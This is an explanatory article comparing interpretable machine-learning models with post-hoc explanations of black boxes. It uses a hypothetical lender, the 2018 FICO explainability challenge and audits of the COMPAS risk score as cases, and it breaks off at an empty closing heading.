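# Why explain a black-box model instead of training an interpretable one

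## Two ways to get an understandable model

A predictive model in machine learning is a function that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. A computer fits the function to records of past cases, and many modern models are too complicated for anyone to see what rule they follow. People who need to understand the predictions can either train and use a model simple enough to follow, or keep the complicated model and build an explanation of it. Research on both approaches goes under the overlapping names "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI".

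Suppose a lender has a neural network, a model that computes its prediction through many thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The network uses forty facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and years in the current job, to predict whether the applicant would default, and the lender refuses anyone predicted to default. Its managers want to know what the network is doing. One analyst proposes to explain the network. Another would rather set it aside and fit a decision tree to the file of old loans. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests ("is income below 20,000?"), and this one would be short enough to print on a page. Both analysts may well produce a one-page tree, but the two trees would mean different things.

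### Black boxes and interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any person to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. The lender's network is too complicated for the lender's own staff to understand, and it is also secret from refused applicants.

A simple model can also be secret. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, consider lenders whose model is a short set of if-then rules that they do not want competitors to copy. Suppose one rule refuses everybody with an income under 5,000. The lender can tell a 19-year-old that it refuses people with an income under 5,000 who are 20 or younger. This explanation is true, because the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions, but it hides the fact that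 the rule does not depend on age.

An interpretable model makes the predictions itself, by a calculation that a person can follow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a strict test: a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Short decision trees pass, and so do points scores, where each fact about the applicant adds or subtracts a few points. Additive models are interpretable in a looser sense, because their prediction is a sum of contributions from single features or pairs of features, and a reader can plot and examine each contribution separately. A model's size matters at least as much as its type. A tree with thousands of branches fails the test, and the same article points out that a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

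### Explanations made after training

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour and is produced after training without changing the model, so the predictions stay the same. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, separate global explanations, which cover the whole logic of a model, from local ones, which give the reasons for a single decision. The lender's managers want a global explanation, while a refused applicant wants a local one. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that most techniques in the field are post-hoc, but that the explanation may not follow the reasoning that produced the prediction.

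One common post-hoc explanation is a surrogate model, an interpretable model fitted to another model's outputs to describe it. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) build surrogate trees. They first estimate how the facts about people are distributed, using the inputs they have. The tree starts as a single leaf. To split a leaf, their algorithm generates records of hypothetical people who would end up in that leaf, runs the black box on them, and picks the yes-or-no test that best separates the black box's answers. Ordinary tree-fitting runs short of records in the deeper branches because each test divides the remaining records again. This algorithm can keep generating records for those branches as long as it can run the black box.

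Distillation is the wider practice of training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A surrogate tree is a student used to describe its teacher. Other students replace the teacher, often because they are smaller and need less computation. If the lender extracted a tree from its network and then used the tree to decide loans, the tree would be the lender's model rather than an explanation of the network, and its own mistakes would affect applicants.

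### Two training targets

Write x for the facts about an applicant, y for what the applicant went on to do (default or repay), f(x) for the network's prediction, and g for the tree that an analyst is about to train. Both analysts search through the same set of short trees. They differ in the answers that they ask the tree to match:

- **Direct model:** choose g to minimise the average of loss(g(x), y)
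- **Surrogate:** choose g to minimise the average of loss(g(x), f(x))

The loss is a penalty for a mismatch, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

This small change in the formula has large practical effects. The lender waits years for outcomes and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The network's predictions take very little computation and can be made for anyone, including made-up applicants. But a surrogate also copies the network's errors. If the network wrongly marks down everyone who works for a small firm, a good surrogate should do the same.

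A surrogate can match its model's predictions closely and still predict the real outcomes less accurately than a simple model trained on them directly. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compared three models of medical insurance charges. Two models rarely predict exactly the same amount of money, so the comparison uses R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. A linear model trained directly on the charges reached an R² of 0.78, and a neural network reached 0.87. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the real charges was only 0.67.

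The direction of that result is expected, because no linear model can have a smaller squared error on the cases used for fitting than the one chosen to minimise it. This is not guaranteed on new cases. The size of the gap is harder to believe. If least squares had fitted both linear models to the same large set of cases, a linear function of the inputs would have to account for about 85% of the network's remaining squared error, and a linear correction would have raised the network from 0.87 to 0.98. Something in the fitting or the choice of test cases probably widened the gap. The work is a short preprint by a single author, and the 0.67 is weak evidence on its own.

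### What fidelity measures

For a model that sorts cases into classes, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the model it describes. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, define it as a probability, which in the notation above is:

fidelity of g to f under D = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ], for x drawn from D

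D is a probability distribution over inputs, which describes which applicants turn up and how often. The formula does not include outcomes. An analyst who can run the network can draw 1,000 applicants from D, compare the two answers for each, and estimate a fidelity of about 90% to within roughly two percentage points.

A fidelity figure means little without its D. The lender might draw D from last year's applicants, or it might give every combination of the forty facts an equal chance, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in their current job. A tree could have high fidelity on one and low fidelity on the other. For this reason *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of how to reconstruct models from their answers, reports fidelity both on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space and on real test data. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a network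 learned to predict California house prices from data in the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 in that range, but only 0.29 in the lowest tenth of incomes.

Narrowing D can also help. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) explains this geometrically. A straight line can closely follow a short stretch of a winding boundary between two classes, though not the whole boundary. A local surrogate is a surrogate whose D covers only cases close to the one being explained.

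Fidelity also limits how accurate a surrogate can be. Suppose that the network is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants and that the tree agrees with it on 900. There are only two classes, so wherever the tree disagrees with the network, exactly one of them is right. If all 100 disagreements fall on applicants whom the network had judged correctly, the tree loses 100 correct answers and is right about 800. If all 100 fall on the network's mistakes, the tree corrects every one and is right about all 1,000. In general, for a network with accuracy a and a tree with fidelity b, let s be the share of cases where the network is wrong and the tree disagrees with it. Then

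accuracy of the tree = a + b − 1 + 2s

When a and b are both 0.9, s can be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the tree's accuracy is between 80% and 100%. If the disagreements were independent of the network's mistakes, s would be 0.01 and the tree would be right 82% of the time. An analyst needs outcome data to find out where in this range a tree falls.

A surrogate can also match a black box's answers without matching its reasons. Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models from the start, points out that the two may agree almost everywhere while using completely different features. For example, the lender's tree might test the applicant's postcode where the network uses income, and their answers would hardly differ if rich and poor applicants live in different areas.

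Separately trained models show something similar. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then deleted one sentence at a time to see which sentences shifted each model's answer. (A "surrogate" here is an open model that stands in for a closed one.) For the median pair of models, the R² was 0.72 between their leanings towards yes or no and 0.45 between the effects of the deletions. Part of that gap comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is yes with those whose correct answer is no. The gap narrows within each group and can reverse where both models answer correctly.

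### What an outsider can reach

The lender's analysts can open every file. An auditor, a regulator or a refused applicant usually holds much less.

| What the outsider holds | What it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Past inputs and scores only | Fitting a surrogate to those cases and measuring its fidelity on them | Changing one fact about an applicant to see whether the score moves |
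| Query access: submitting chosen inputs and seeing the outputs | That test, and a surrogate for any D the outsider cares about | The calculation inside the model |
| Weight access: reading the model's internal parameters | Everything that queries permit, plus tracing the calculation and retraining a copy | The data and the decisions that produced the model |
| Training data with outcomes | Training an interpretable model directly, and looking for groups with few records | What the lender's own network does |

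The last row is easy to misjudge because the same training data can lead to many different models, depending on the type of model, the settings and the training method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) concludes that an auditor often cannot establish a system's behaviour from its training data. It treats query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. It compares query access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

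Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries are useful but not enough. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors miss rare failures, and an auditor who sees only final outputs cannot tell the model apart from a filter placed in front of it. Owners still have reasons to limit access, including trade secrets, the privacy of the people in the data, and security. Even query access reveals a lot, because an outsider with enough queries can train a copy nearly as accurate as the original, as Zhong and colleagues explain.

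### Questions about the model and questions about the world

"Why did the network refuse this applicant?" is a question about what one particular model does, while "What makes borrowers default?" is about which factors predict or cause default in the world, whatever model anyone uses. The two are easy to confuse because the answer to each is usually a list of important features.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the difference using a linear model, whose workings are fully visible. They trained it on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Then they computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging how much the expected prediction changes as each feature becomes known. One version ignores the statistical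 links between features. For a linear model, a feature's share is then its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average, so body mass index, which has no coefficient, gets zero. The other version keeps the links, and it gave body mass index a nonzero share because it is correlated with waist size and the other features in the model. Zero is the right answer for somebody asking what this model uses, but it would mislead somebody asking what is associated with early death.

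The same paper tries both versions on a practical case of each question. For loan applicants, the authors ranked the features by importance and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that cuts the links, because that version gives credit only to features the model uses. This tests the explanation more than it advises applicants, who cannot always move a feature to the average. For leukaemia patients, the authors simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew the true causes. The version that keeps the links found more of the 40.

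A lender can use a tree fitted to old loans to learn what predicts default, though not necessarily what causes it. The tree and the network may refuse different applicants, so the lender can't rely on the tree to explain why the network refused someone. A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs may help explain that refusal, depending on how closely it matches the network, but it provides no independent evidence about default.

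There are three reasons someone might explain an existing model instead of training an interpretable one. The records needed for training may be private or otherwise unavailable. The person may have only partial access to the model, such as its past scores or the ability to query it. Or the person may be asking about that specific model.

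## The FICO credit competition of 2018: when an interpretable model was the better choice

In December 2017 FICO, whose credit scores most large American lenders use, announced a public contest called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, with Google and several universities as partners. American law requires lenders to be able to give a rejected applicant up to four main factors that lowered their score, as Davis, Lo and colleagues explain in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (2023). FICO wanted the accuracy of newer machine-learning methods but thought lenders could not use them under these rules. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* quoted FICO's view that machine-learning algorithms were "neither interpretable nor explainable".

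FICO gave entrants about 10,000 anonymised records of homeowners who had opened a line of credit secured on their house. Each record held 23 facts from a credit bureau, such as how long ago the borrower had opened their first account. It also showed whether the borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Entrants had to predict this outcome and explain their predictions.

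Rudin, who entered the contest, writes that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. But the challenge description on OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, called for models with "both high accuracy and explainability" and written explanations of how a trained model works. This looser wording allowed an interpretable model, even if the organisers did not expect one.

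### How the Duke model computes a risk

Rudin's team, based mostly at Duke University, decided against a black box. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* that the team did so because each of the 23 facts already meant something to a lender, and most learning methods reach nearly the same accuracy on such data. A neural network helps more when it must build its own meaningful features, for example from the pixels in a photograph.

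The team's model sorts the 23 facts into ten groups of one to four. It works out a risk of default from each group alone and then combines the ten risks. One group covers late payments, for example, and another covers the length of the borrower's credit history. The simplest group contains only the "external risk estimate", a kind of credit score on which higher is better. The model gives points for it like this:

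| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| 63 or below | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or above | −1.094 |

Two formulas turn points into a prediction:

risk from group k = σ(bₖ + points for the facts in group k)

overall risk = σ(b + α₁ × risk from group 1 + … + α₁₀ × risk from group 10)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A borrower with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points, which the model converts into a group risk of 81.9%. (For those numbers to agree, the constant bₖ must be about −0.29.)

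Training fits the points, the constants b and the weights α to what borrowers actually did, so the model is not a surrogate. The training method forbids negative weights and makes the points fall as the external risk estimate rises, so a higher, and therefore better, estimate can never increase the predicted risk. FICO had asked for this property for several of the facts, and an ordinary neural network does not guarantee it.

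The same calculation supplies reasons for a refusal. In one of the team's examples, a borrower had a predicted risk of 95.2%, and the largest contributions came from late payments and a short credit history. The team's method then listed four main factors. Two of them, an average time on file of 48 months or less and an average of 69 months or less, are nearly the same reason. Even with an interpretable model, turning the output into a good letter to an applicant takes some care.

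The team also added post-hoc explanations. One is the rule that the model predicted a high risk for all 700 past borrowers who had an external risk estimate below 63 and were using more than 73% of their revolving credit. The rule is true of those 700 people but does not describe how the model calculated their risk, so the team calls it a summary.

### Accuracy and the judges' response

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with several black boxes. They split the data into ten parts and tested every model on each part after training it on the other nine. Davis and colleagues, one of whom worked at FICO, later ran their own comparison on the same data. The table shows the percentage of borrowers that each model classified correctly. "Facts in ranges" means the researchers first divided each fact's values into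 ranges, as in the points table above.

| Model | Duke test, original facts | Duke test, facts in ranges | 2023 retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke additive model | – | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9 | 73.1 | – |
| Best neural network | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| XGBoost (many trees added together) | 70.9 | 73.2 | – |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 67.9 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Shallow decision tree | – | – | 72.3 |
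| One rule | – | – | 70.7 |

In the Duke test, the additive model beat the best black box by 0.6 points, but its results varied by about two points from one part of the data to another. How the data was prepared mattered more than which model was used. Dividing the variables into ranges improved the best neural network and logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, by 3.2 points each.

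Researchers who test their own model against others have a reason to want it to do best. Rudin herself complains that authors tune their own methods more carefully than rival ones, and the Duke team's random forest looks weak beside the one in the retest. But the retest still found little difference in accuracy between the neural network, at 74.75%, and the Duke model, at 74.12%. That is a difference of about 12 people in a test set of 1,973, and the standard error of each figure was close to one percentage point. A gap this small may well be due to chance, although Davis and colleagues say that the network outperforms the Duke model. A second neural network, trained on a different encoding of the same facts, scored 74.10%.

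The last row of the table shows that a single rule, rejecting everyone with an external risk estimate below 72, classified 70.7% of borrowers correctly. The other 22 facts and all the modelling added only about four percentage points. The external risk estimate is itself a credit score, and Davis and colleagues concede that it may not be interpretable. A person can follow how the Duke model uses the score but can't tell from the model how the score was produced.

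Teams from IBM, Duke and New York University won prizes in FICO's competition. The judges scored how useful an explanation was to a data scientist who had not seen the model's prediction, and how long it took to read. The Duke team received the FICO Recognition Award, which was separate from the prize for the highest score. FICO's head of product management said the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable", but Rudin concluded that the complexity had been unnecessary.

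### Rudin's argument

The competition is one example in Rudin's case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. If a surrogate gave the same answer as the black box for every possible input, it could replace the black box. When a black box is too complicated to replace this way, any simpler model must give a different answer for some inputs. A surrogate with a fidelity of 90% gives a different answer from the black box in one case out of ten. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the surrogate nor the black box.

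The logic is sound for a surrogate meant to reproduce the whole model, but the conclusion about trust goes too far. Someone who can run both models on a refused applicant's details can see whether they agree, and can discard the surrogate if they don't. Agreement would still not prove that the two models reached their result in the same way. Other explanations are not meant to reproduce the model. The rule about the 700 borrowers, for example, leaves a lot out but is correct about every one of them. Rudin accepts such statements if people call them summaries or trends rather than explanations.

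Rudin argues that interpretable models usually aren't much less accurate than black boxes, at least for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact. If they were, an imperfect explanation of a black box might still be worth having. Her other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the learning methods differed by at most 1%. The larger improvements came after the researchers studied their models and corrected mistakes they found in the data, a benefit that a contest on a fixed dataset can't measure.

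She is more cautious about images and sound, where neural networks have a large advantage over older methods. For images, she recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird. These have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from, though she admits they are harder to train.

Rudin argues that companies keep selling black boxes because secrecy is profitable. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if it published a short formula that anyone could use for free. It also has a reason to make the formula complicated, because outsiders could work out a very simple one from its predictions. Meanwhile, the people it misjudges suffer the consequences of its mistakes. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret score used in American courts, which was no more accurate than three short rules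 on data from one Florida county.

She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. In the Duke team's competition entry, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they may have served FICO's customers better than they served FICO, since a company might prefer to keep its model secret.

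This part of the argument explains why black boxes are common, but it doesn't show whether explanations of them work. An honest company may also have ordinary reasons to avoid an interpretable model. Someone who knew about lending had to sort the 23 facts into sensible groups, and finding the best short set of rules can be a very hard computing problem. Rudin acknowledges both difficulties and thinks the effort is worthwhile when a mistake could ruin someone's life.

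### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. It depends on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that come within a chosen margin of the best one. (The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.) For a family of models F, an average loss L and a margin ε:

Rashomon set = all f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(best model) + ε

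In the 2023 retest, Davis and colleagues tried eight models, and the best classified 74.75% of borrowers correctly. Five of the eight, including the best, were within one percentage point of that accuracy: two neural networks, a random forest, a deep decision tree and the Duke model. The shallow tree was within 2.5 points. The full set of models within either margin would be far larger, because it includes models that nobody has tried.

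The argument is that many different models fit a limited number of records about equally well. If these models are varied enough, a simple function probably comes close to at least one of them and will therefore be nearly as accurate.

A large set does not guarantee a simple model, because it might contain only slight variations on one complicated network. Rudin presents the argument as a theory that still needs testing. Her evidence is that very different methods often score about the same on the same data, as they did on FICO's. The argument also doesn't include a method for finding the simple model, although software for this has improved. One program found the best short list of rules for the Florida data in under a minute.

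The Rashomon set makes it harder to learn about a particular model, because equally accurate models can make different predictions. Two models that each classify 74% of borrowers correctly could disagree about as many as 52% of them if they were never wrong about the same borrower, although the errors of real models overlap much more than that.

Insurance pricing provides a newer test of Rudin's claim about accuracy. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, use a separate small neural network for each fact about a customer and for selected pairs of facts, then add the outputs. Because the model is additive, nobody has to understand the weights inside the small networks. On real and synthetic insurance data, it was more accurate in most cases than both standard actuarial models and black boxes, though here too the researchers were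 testing their own model.

Not every interpretable model does so well. In Eshbaugh's experiment on medical insurance charges, even the linear model trained directly on the charges was much less accurate than the neural network. The experiment did not include an additive model, which can fit curves and combinations of variables that a linear model misses, so it does not show that every interpretable model would have been less accurate.

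### Approximate explanations in medicine

The Duke team could choose what to build, but a doctor may have to work with a black box the hospital has already bought. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that explanations are useful to such a doctor even though they only approximate how the model reaches its outputs. They claim that explanations can improve doctors' functional understanding of a black box, make doctors more accurate when they work with it, and help them justify their decisions. Their article is a philosophical defence and not a clinical trial, so a reader may want to ask what evidence would support each claim.

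Functional understanding means knowing how a system behaves, such as which changes to a patient's record would raise the predicted risk, without knowing how it calculates. An approximation can provide this, and Rudin's point of logic does not rule it out. The FICO data offer some evidence, though about borrowers rather than patients. Davis and colleagues explained their neural network with LIME, a method that generates altered versions of one person's record, runs the network on them and fits a linear surrogate to its outputs. On average, these local surrogates matched the network with an R² of 0.88.

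However, many of the altered records described people who could not exist, such as borrowers with more accounts in good standing than accounts in total. The average record broke 2.6 of 12 consistency rules. The researchers then made the method respect the correlations between the facts. The R² rose to 0.90, but the average record still broke about two rules. The surrogates were therefore describing the network's behaviour partly on impossible borrowers. A doctor using such an explanation would want to know how well it held up on real patients.

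Researchers could test whether explanations make doctors more accurate by showing some doctors only the prediction and others the prediction with an explanation, then comparing their diagnoses. The result is hard to predict, because even an explanation that misdescribes the model might draw a doctor's attention to something real on a scan, while a persuasive one might lead the doctor to accept a wrong prediction. FICO's judging offers little evidence on this, because it tested how useful explanations were to data scientists, not whether they improved anyone's decisions.

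The claim about justification looks the weakest. Rudin describes an image classifier given a picture of a dog. One map highlighted the parts of the picture that counted towards "Siberian husky", another highlighted those that counted towards "transverse flute", and the two maps looked almost the same. A map that fits an absurd answer as well as the right one gives no reason to believe the right one. A doctor can still use such a map as a hint about where to look, but a fracture found there, rather than the map, would justify the diagnosis.

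Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes researchers who go further, saying that post-hoc explanations give "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They also warn that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a contradictory explanation. This second claim is easier to test, since anyone with query access can alter an image slightly and compare the results.

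Hatherley had earlier written more critically about AI in medicine. His doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), which he posted online in 2025, argues that machine learning is likely to damage trust, understanding and communication between doctors and patients. One chapter, written with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, also appeared as *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). The thesis predicts this damage but doesn't measure it, and it covers medical AI in general. It is still relevant to approximate explanations, because a doctor with only a rough account of a model can't tell a patient exactly what the model did. The two positions are compatible, because an interpretable model might be best for patients, and a rough explanation might still be better than none where a hospital already uses a black box.

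### What made direct training possible

The Duke team could train its own model because FICO released the records together with their outcomes. The records covered only people who had received credit, and about half of them had fallen seriously behind on payments, a far larger share than among borrowers in general. A predicted risk of 95.2% would therefore be too high for the ordinary market. A black box trained on the same records would have had the same limitations.

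The team also had no existing model to explain, and no applicants were waiting to hear why a neural network had turned them down. Davis and colleagues had to train a network before they could explain one. A lender that copied them would be accepting approximate explanations in return for an extra 0.63 points of accuracy, and that gain may not be real.

Finally, contestants had to predict which borrowers would fall 90 days behind on payments. Any model that predicted this well was acceptable, so the Duke team could choose one that people can follow. However well it predicted default, their model could not have been used to explain why a borrower's existing FICO score was low, because that score came from a different model.

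## The COMPAS risk score: explaining a model outsiders can neither open nor query

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that American courts, jails and probation offices use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells the software. It combines a defendant's criminal record with questionnaire answers to produce whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

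Northpointe does not publish the full COMPAS formula. In its 2016 ruling on the use of COMPAS, *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the company considers the score "a proprietary instrument and a trade secret" (quoted in *Layered Opacity*, 2022).

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) includes a short interpretable model for the same task. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A judge could apply that rule in seconds, but it would not explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a score of 8.

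### What the journalists obtained

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court hearings.

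The data therefore contained past scores, later arrests and a few facts about each person, such as age, race, sex and number of prior offences. It did not include the formula, the records Northpointe used to build it, or most of the questionnaire answers. The reporters also could not query the model.

ProPublica used logistic regression on 6,172 of these people to examine who received a score above "low". Holding the other recorded facts fixed, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score. Women were 19% more likely than men, and people under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as people aged 25 to 45. Northpointe objected that the regression was badly specified. The reporters replied in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they were studying who gets a high score, not trying to predict who would reoffend. Who gets a high score is a question about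 the model, so their regression was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS.

### One model for the scores and one for the arrests

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed an audit for people who have old scores and outcomes but cannot run the model. The audit fits two additive models to data on the same people, using the same features. A surrogate model learns to predict the COMPAS score, and an outcome model learns to predict whether a person was arrested again.

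S(x) is the COMPAS score of a person with features x, and Ŝ(x) is the surrogate's prediction. The outcome O is 1 if the person is arrested again and 0 if not, and p(x) is the outcome model's probability of a new arrest.

- **Surrogate:** choose Ŝ to minimise the average of (S(x) − Ŝ(x))²
- **Outcome model:** choose p to minimise the average of −[O × log p(x) + (1 − O) × log(1 − p(x))]

The outcome model's penalty is larger when it gave a low probability to what actually happened. An auditor who wants to know whether COMPAS treats 19-year-olds as riskier than their arrest records justify needs the surrogate to estimate how COMPAS scores them and the outcome model to estimate how risky they actually are.

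Because both models are additive, each has a separate curve for age, and the auditor can subtract the curve for arrests from the curve for COMPAS scores. A positive difference at age 19 means COMPAS adds more risk at that age than the arrests support. Tan and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree or neural network from another, so the two models must belong to a class that allows this comparison.

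The two models also need a common scale, because one predicts a score and the other a probability. The method converts probabilities to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and checks whether the risk score rises linearly with the log odds of the outcome. COMPAS scores did, but for a Chicago police score the relationship was nearly flat below 350 and then rose sharply, perhaps because the score's makers had stretched part of the scale or because the population had changed. For such scores, the method first fits a rising curve that straightens the relationship, then trains the surrogate on the converted scores. Because this conversion ties scores to observed outcomes, it would hide a tendency to overstate everyone's risk, but the comparison can still show which groups a score rates too high relative to others.

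Some differences between the curves will be noise. To estimate how much, Tan and colleagues train both models many times on random parts of the data, always giving the two models the same part. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in a feature's contribution is

difference ± 1.96 × √(Var(surrogate) + Var(outcome model) − 2 × Cov(surrogate, outcome model))

Var measures how much a contribution varies from one training run to another. Cov measures how much the two contributions move together, and subtracting it removes the noise they share. According to the paper, the method tends to overestimate the noise, which makes false alarms less likely. But each interval covers only one point on a curve. With 50 separate ages, two or three differences would fall outside 95% intervals by chance even if the models agreed at every age.

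### Checks on scores whose ingredients were known

Nobody outside the company can check a surrogate of COMPAS against the real formula, so Tan and colleagues tried the method on scores they knew more about. One was a simple score, proposed by other researchers, for whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues computed this score for 126,457 stops from 2012, using data with 40 features, and fitted a surrogate to it. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

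The Chicago police score, which estimates a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, provided a harder check. The city released 16 features and said that its model used only eight of them. The surrogate, trained on all 16, assigned importance to those eight and almost none to the others, which included race and sex. Some of the unused features did help the outcome model predict shootings, so someone who looked only at that model could have wrongly concluded that the police score relied on them.

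Both checks were easier than the COMPAS audit because the data contained every feature that the scores used. The New York score was also a plain sum with no noise. These results show that the method works when the data contains the features behind a score, but ProPublica's records lacked many of the features that COMPAS used.

### What the comparison found

| Feature | COMPAS surrogate compared with the outcome model |
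|---|---|
| Prior offences | Nearly the same effect over most of the range |
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70, but low risk at 18 and 19, where the outcome model's risk was highest; the two also differ above 70 |
| Race | More risk for black defendants, and less for white defendants, than the arrests support |
| Gender | More risk for women, and less for men, than the arrests support |

The gender result fits other evidence in the same records. ProPublica found that among defendants with a high COMPAS score, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. The result for the oldest defendants is less certain because people over 70 made up 0.5% of a sample of fewer than 7,000, which is at most 35 people.

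The race result depends on measuring reoffending by new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes. Tan and colleagues warn that the arrest data may reflect historical discrimination against black Americans. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour, the data exaggerate black people's risk of reoffending, and COMPAS would overstate that risk by even more than the comparison suggests.

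The paper also warns that each difference could have several causes, and that identifying the right one would take further tests. The training data for COMPAS or the audit data may include too few people of a certain kind. The COMPAS formula may also be simpler than the outcome model. The effect of being very young on rearrest depended strongly on gender, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay in jail. A formula that cannot represent such combinations might compensate by giving all 18-year-olds a lower score. The company might also have deliberately kept the formula simple at extreme ages, where there is little data. Or COMPAS might use features that the auditors do not have.

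Northpointe's *FAQ Document* says the company developed the general score on people in presentence investigations and people entering probation. Broward County applied it to defendants awaiting trial. The document also says the company norms COMPAS to male and female populations. If a county ranked women only against other women, a woman could get a higher score than a man with the same underlying risk. It is unclear whether Broward did this, though ProPublica reports that the county did not use the company's custom test for women.

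### Testing for missing features

Suppose COMPAS adds points for heavy drug use, and heavy drug use also predicts new arrests. The audit data has no record of drug use. The surrogate will then underestimate heavy users' scores and the outcome model will underestimate their risk, so both models will make larger errors on the same people.

Tan and colleagues tested this by measuring the size of each model's error for every person and calculating the correlation between the two. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the New York, Chicago and Lending Club data, the correlation never rose above 0.03, and most of the intervals included zero. The authors conclude that the records ProPublica collected probably lack important features that COMPAS uses.

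The test cannot detect a missing feature that raises the COMPAS score but is unrelated to new arrests, because only the surrogate would make extra errors. A correlation of about 0.1 could also arise, for example, because both models do worst on people of middling risk, whose yes-or-no outcomes are hardest to predict and whose scores can be wrong in either direction.

Fidelity gives more direct evidence. Because COMPAS scores are numbers, fidelity can be measured by the root-mean-square error, which is the typical size of a miss, with large misses weighted more heavily. On the 1-to-10 scale, the error was 2.11 for a linear surrogate, 2.01 for the additive one and 2.02 for a random forest. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.87, so these surrogates would account for roughly half of the variation. A two-point miss can turn a low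 score into a medium one.

Missing features are the most likely explanation for the error. A shortage of records does not seem to be the cause, since adding 3,000 people who had scores but no known outcomes lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. A more flexible model did not help much either.

Lending Club, an online lending company, was a more favourable case, since the test found no sign of missing features. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than in later years. The same pattern was much weaker in the surrogate of the company's risk rating. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its ratings cautiously and with some delay.

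### Recovering the age term

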